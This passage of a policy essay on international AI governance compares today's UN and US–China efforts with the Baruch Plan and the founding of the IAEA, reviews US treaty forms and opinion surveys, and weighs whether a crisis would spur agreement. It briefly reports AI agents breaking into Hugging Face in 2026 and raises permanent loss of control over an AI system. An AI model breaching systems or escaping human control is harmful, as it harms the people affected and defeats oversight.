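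The American government turned these proposals down in September, as it had other proposals for global governance. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios had already called for countries to reject global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In his speech there, he recalled that Vice President Vance had moved the discussion from safety to opportunity a year earlier (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The refusal therefore followed established policy, and a better argument from Altman or Amodei would probably not have changed it.

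China accepts oversight within a UN framework, which sounds more favourable. But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China can therefore support a UN process without giving up much, as long as the process does not include inspectors.

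The United States and China can each veto a binding decision by the UN Security Council, but not a vote in the General Assembly, where a majority could start treaty negotiations without either country. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after less than four months of negotiations. It took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Countries might negotiate an AI treaty without the United States and China just as quickly, but it would cover about 10% of the world's large-scale computing power.

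The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. That session will be the last unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue's mandate. Guterres will have left office by then, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical because the new Secretary-General will have to keep the July initiatives going. A longer mandate and a working group on incident reporting would be a realistic success in May. If delegates only agree to keep talking, governments that want limits soon should put their effort elsewhere.

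### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

The first attempt to control a dangerous technology through the UN began in January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the General Assembly created a commission to propose ways to control atomic energy. In the United States, then the only country with the bomb, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. The committee doubted that inspectors could reliably catch cheating by a state that ran such plants, but if no state was allowed to have one, finding one would prove a violation.

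Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to present the plan, added the conditions that punishment for violators would be certain and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. American leaders thought they would be giving up their bombs for a promise they could not check. Soviet leaders thought they would be opening their country to inspectors and ending their own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons.

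In July 1946, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something smaller, an agency that would receive nuclear material from governments and supply it for peaceful uses. Soviet leaders at first wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before discussing it, then dropped that condition and joined the drafting. In October 1956, 81 countries unanimously approved the statute of the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

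By then the Soviet Union had its own weapons, so joining the agency would not leave it permanently behind. Relations had also improved a little since Stalin's death in 1953. The new agency would not own mines or take away anyone's bombs, and each power kept its veto. The agency could also offer help with reactors, which many countries wanted. It would mainly inspect other countries, and neither superpower wanted more states to have the bomb.

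The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came late and began with limited powers. The United States had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs in the summer of 1946 and more than 5,000 when the agency opened in 1957. At first the IAEA could inspect only material and equipment that states had obtained through it or placed under its supervision. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended inspections to all the nuclear material of its members without nuclear weapons, but it took effect only in 1970.

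The most useful lesson for AI is that the order of concessions matters. If an agreement let the United States keep its lead until the end of a long process, China would probably see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, which makes the present look more like the 1950s than 1946, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly that lasted another three years. Rivals who are nearly level can take equal steps at the same time, such as each admitting inspectors to one data centre on the same day.

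Starting with a modest agency also worked, because governments could later give new tasks to an organisation that already had staff and laboratories. But getting from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA took eleven years, slightly longer than OpenAI has existed. A modest AI body would need a way to gain powers within months. For example, its founding agreement could include stronger inspection rules that take effect when models pass a set threshold.

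### What an American president can sign

How long an American promise lasts depends partly on its legal form.

| Form | What it requires | How a later president can leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | By giving the notice that the treaty requires | IAEA statute, which the Senate approved by 67 votes to 19 in 1957 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | Usually by giving notice, although related laws remain until Congress repeals them | 1972 interim agreement limiting US and Soviet missiles |
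| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president's consent, within existing powers | By giving notice | Paris climate agreement |
| Political commitment | A signature or joint statement | At once | 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to get, because 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. It is also less durable than it looks. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court had declined in 1979 to decide whether a president may do that. A treaty's main protection is political, since the 67 or more senators who voted for it would likely object to abandoning it.

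The other forms have not lasted as long. President Obama joined the Paris agreement on his own authority in 2016. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The Iran deal did not even require notice to leave, and Trump ended American participation in May 2018, less than three years after negotiators finished the deal. The US–China incident channel appears to be the same kind of commitment, so either leader could close it immediately.

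This may be acceptable for a channel, which both sides will use only while they find it useful, but inspections need a stronger basis. A president can use existing export rules to pressure AI companies, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but probably could not give foreign inspectors a general right to enter a private data centre without a new law. In 1998 the United States signed an agreement that gave IAEA inspectors wider access to its civilian nuclear sites. It took effect only in January 2009, after the Senate consented in 2004 and Congress passed the implementing law in 2006. The agreement still allowed the United States to keep inspectors away from anything that affected national security.

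Military AI raises another difficulty. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that obliges the United States to significantly limit its armed forces or weapons. A president who wanted to avoid Congress would have to leave military systems out of the agreement, and China would then reasonably question whether a limit on civilian AI alone meant much.

A workable sequence would begin with a political commitment on incidents and a request to Congress for the right of inspection. The president can make the commitment immediately, without waiting for Congress to act. The incident channel would also produce some evidence about whether China reports honestly, which senators will want before they vote on anything larger.

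### What the public thinks

Public opinion could make that vote easier. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered American voters in 2024, and 77% favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before answering, so the survey is a better measure of their considered views than of everyday public opinion.

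Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Given a choice, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Asked how the United States should advance the technology, 42% wanted it to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% alone.

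Support is also broad elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy-six percent expected international laws to regulate AI, more than the 69% who expected regulation by their own government.

Americans have also become more willing to cooperate with China. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 American adults whether the United States should "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China" or actively limit the growth of its power. Fifty-three percent chose cooperation, up from 40% the year before. But the question was about China in general, and people may feel differently about cooperating on a technology with military uses.

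None of these questions is about the real choice, which is whether to accept limits on American companies in an agreement that China might break. They also predate the incidents of summer 2026. The results suggest that the public would not be hostile to a president who tried to negotiate, but they are weak evidence that voters would defend a treaty once its opponents called it a gift to China. A better survey would state a drawback of the agreement, such as a two-year delay in new medicines, and the probability that the other side cheats.

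### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think none of the peaceful routes will produce binding limits soon. In their view, the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies through international agreements, China cannot accept intrusive verification, middle powers fear losing access to the technology, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. Better summits and clearer principles will not solve this, because governments and companies want different things, and even allies disagree over basic facts.

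A crisis could change governments' calculations, whether it is a financial collapse, the misuse of an autonomous weapon, or the loss of control over an AI system. Leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and doing nothing would become a worse option than cooperating. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want such a crisis, but they argue that some kind of agreement will follow one, and that its quality will depend on what governments have prepared beforehand.

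They cite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. They treat the response to COVID-19 as a warning, because countries acted separately even though they all faced the same disease. They conclude that responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place.

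The failure of the Baruch Plan is a serious problem for the argument, because it shows that a shock can make governments want an agreement without making them trust each other. Hiroshima had made clear what nuclear weapons could do, and the UN took up the question almost at once, but the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree. The IAEA was founded eleven years later and owed more to an offer of reactors than to any accident.

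The summer of 2026 was a smaller test of the crisis argument. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September the Security Council had met, the United States and China had agreed on a channel, and six companies had signed the accord. The incident was probably not the only cause, since Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold AI talks. None of these steps set a binding limit. Someone who believes the crisis argument can reply that the break-in was too small, but they could say the same of any incident short of a catastrophe, so the argument is hard to disprove.

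Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) propose a more gradual approach. They agree that weak institutions and competition between states stand in the way, but they would strengthen and coordinate the institutions that already exist, which they consider both the most desirable and the most realistic path. Well-funded safety institutes and working contacts between experts would help in either case, so the two views differ less over practical steps than over whether gradual improvement can ever lead to real limits on frontier development.

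A crisis could also make an agreement less likely. If Americans believed that a Chinese model had caused a blackout, Congress would be more likely to fund a faster American programme than to approve a treaty with China. Politicians would blame someone within hours, even though investigators might need weeks to find the cause. And if the crisis was a permanent loss of control over an AI system, governments might never get the chance to apply its lessons in a later negotiation.

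For these reasons, preparing is better than waiting, and it takes few resources. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties with red lines in advance and give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Governments would also decide beforehand which events give their leaders special powers, and keep those powers under democratic control. Developers would need tested ways to shut a model down and trusted channels for telling governments what went wrong.

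The speed of the Chernobyl agreement shows the value of such drafts. In 1985 the IAEA had published guidelines on which nuclear accidents states should report and what they should tell their neighbours. Few governments paid much attention until the accident in April 1986. Negotiators then had a text to work from and turned it into a binding convention by September. A similar draft for AI could start from the Hugging Face break-in and specify which events a developer must report, to which governments, and within how many hours.
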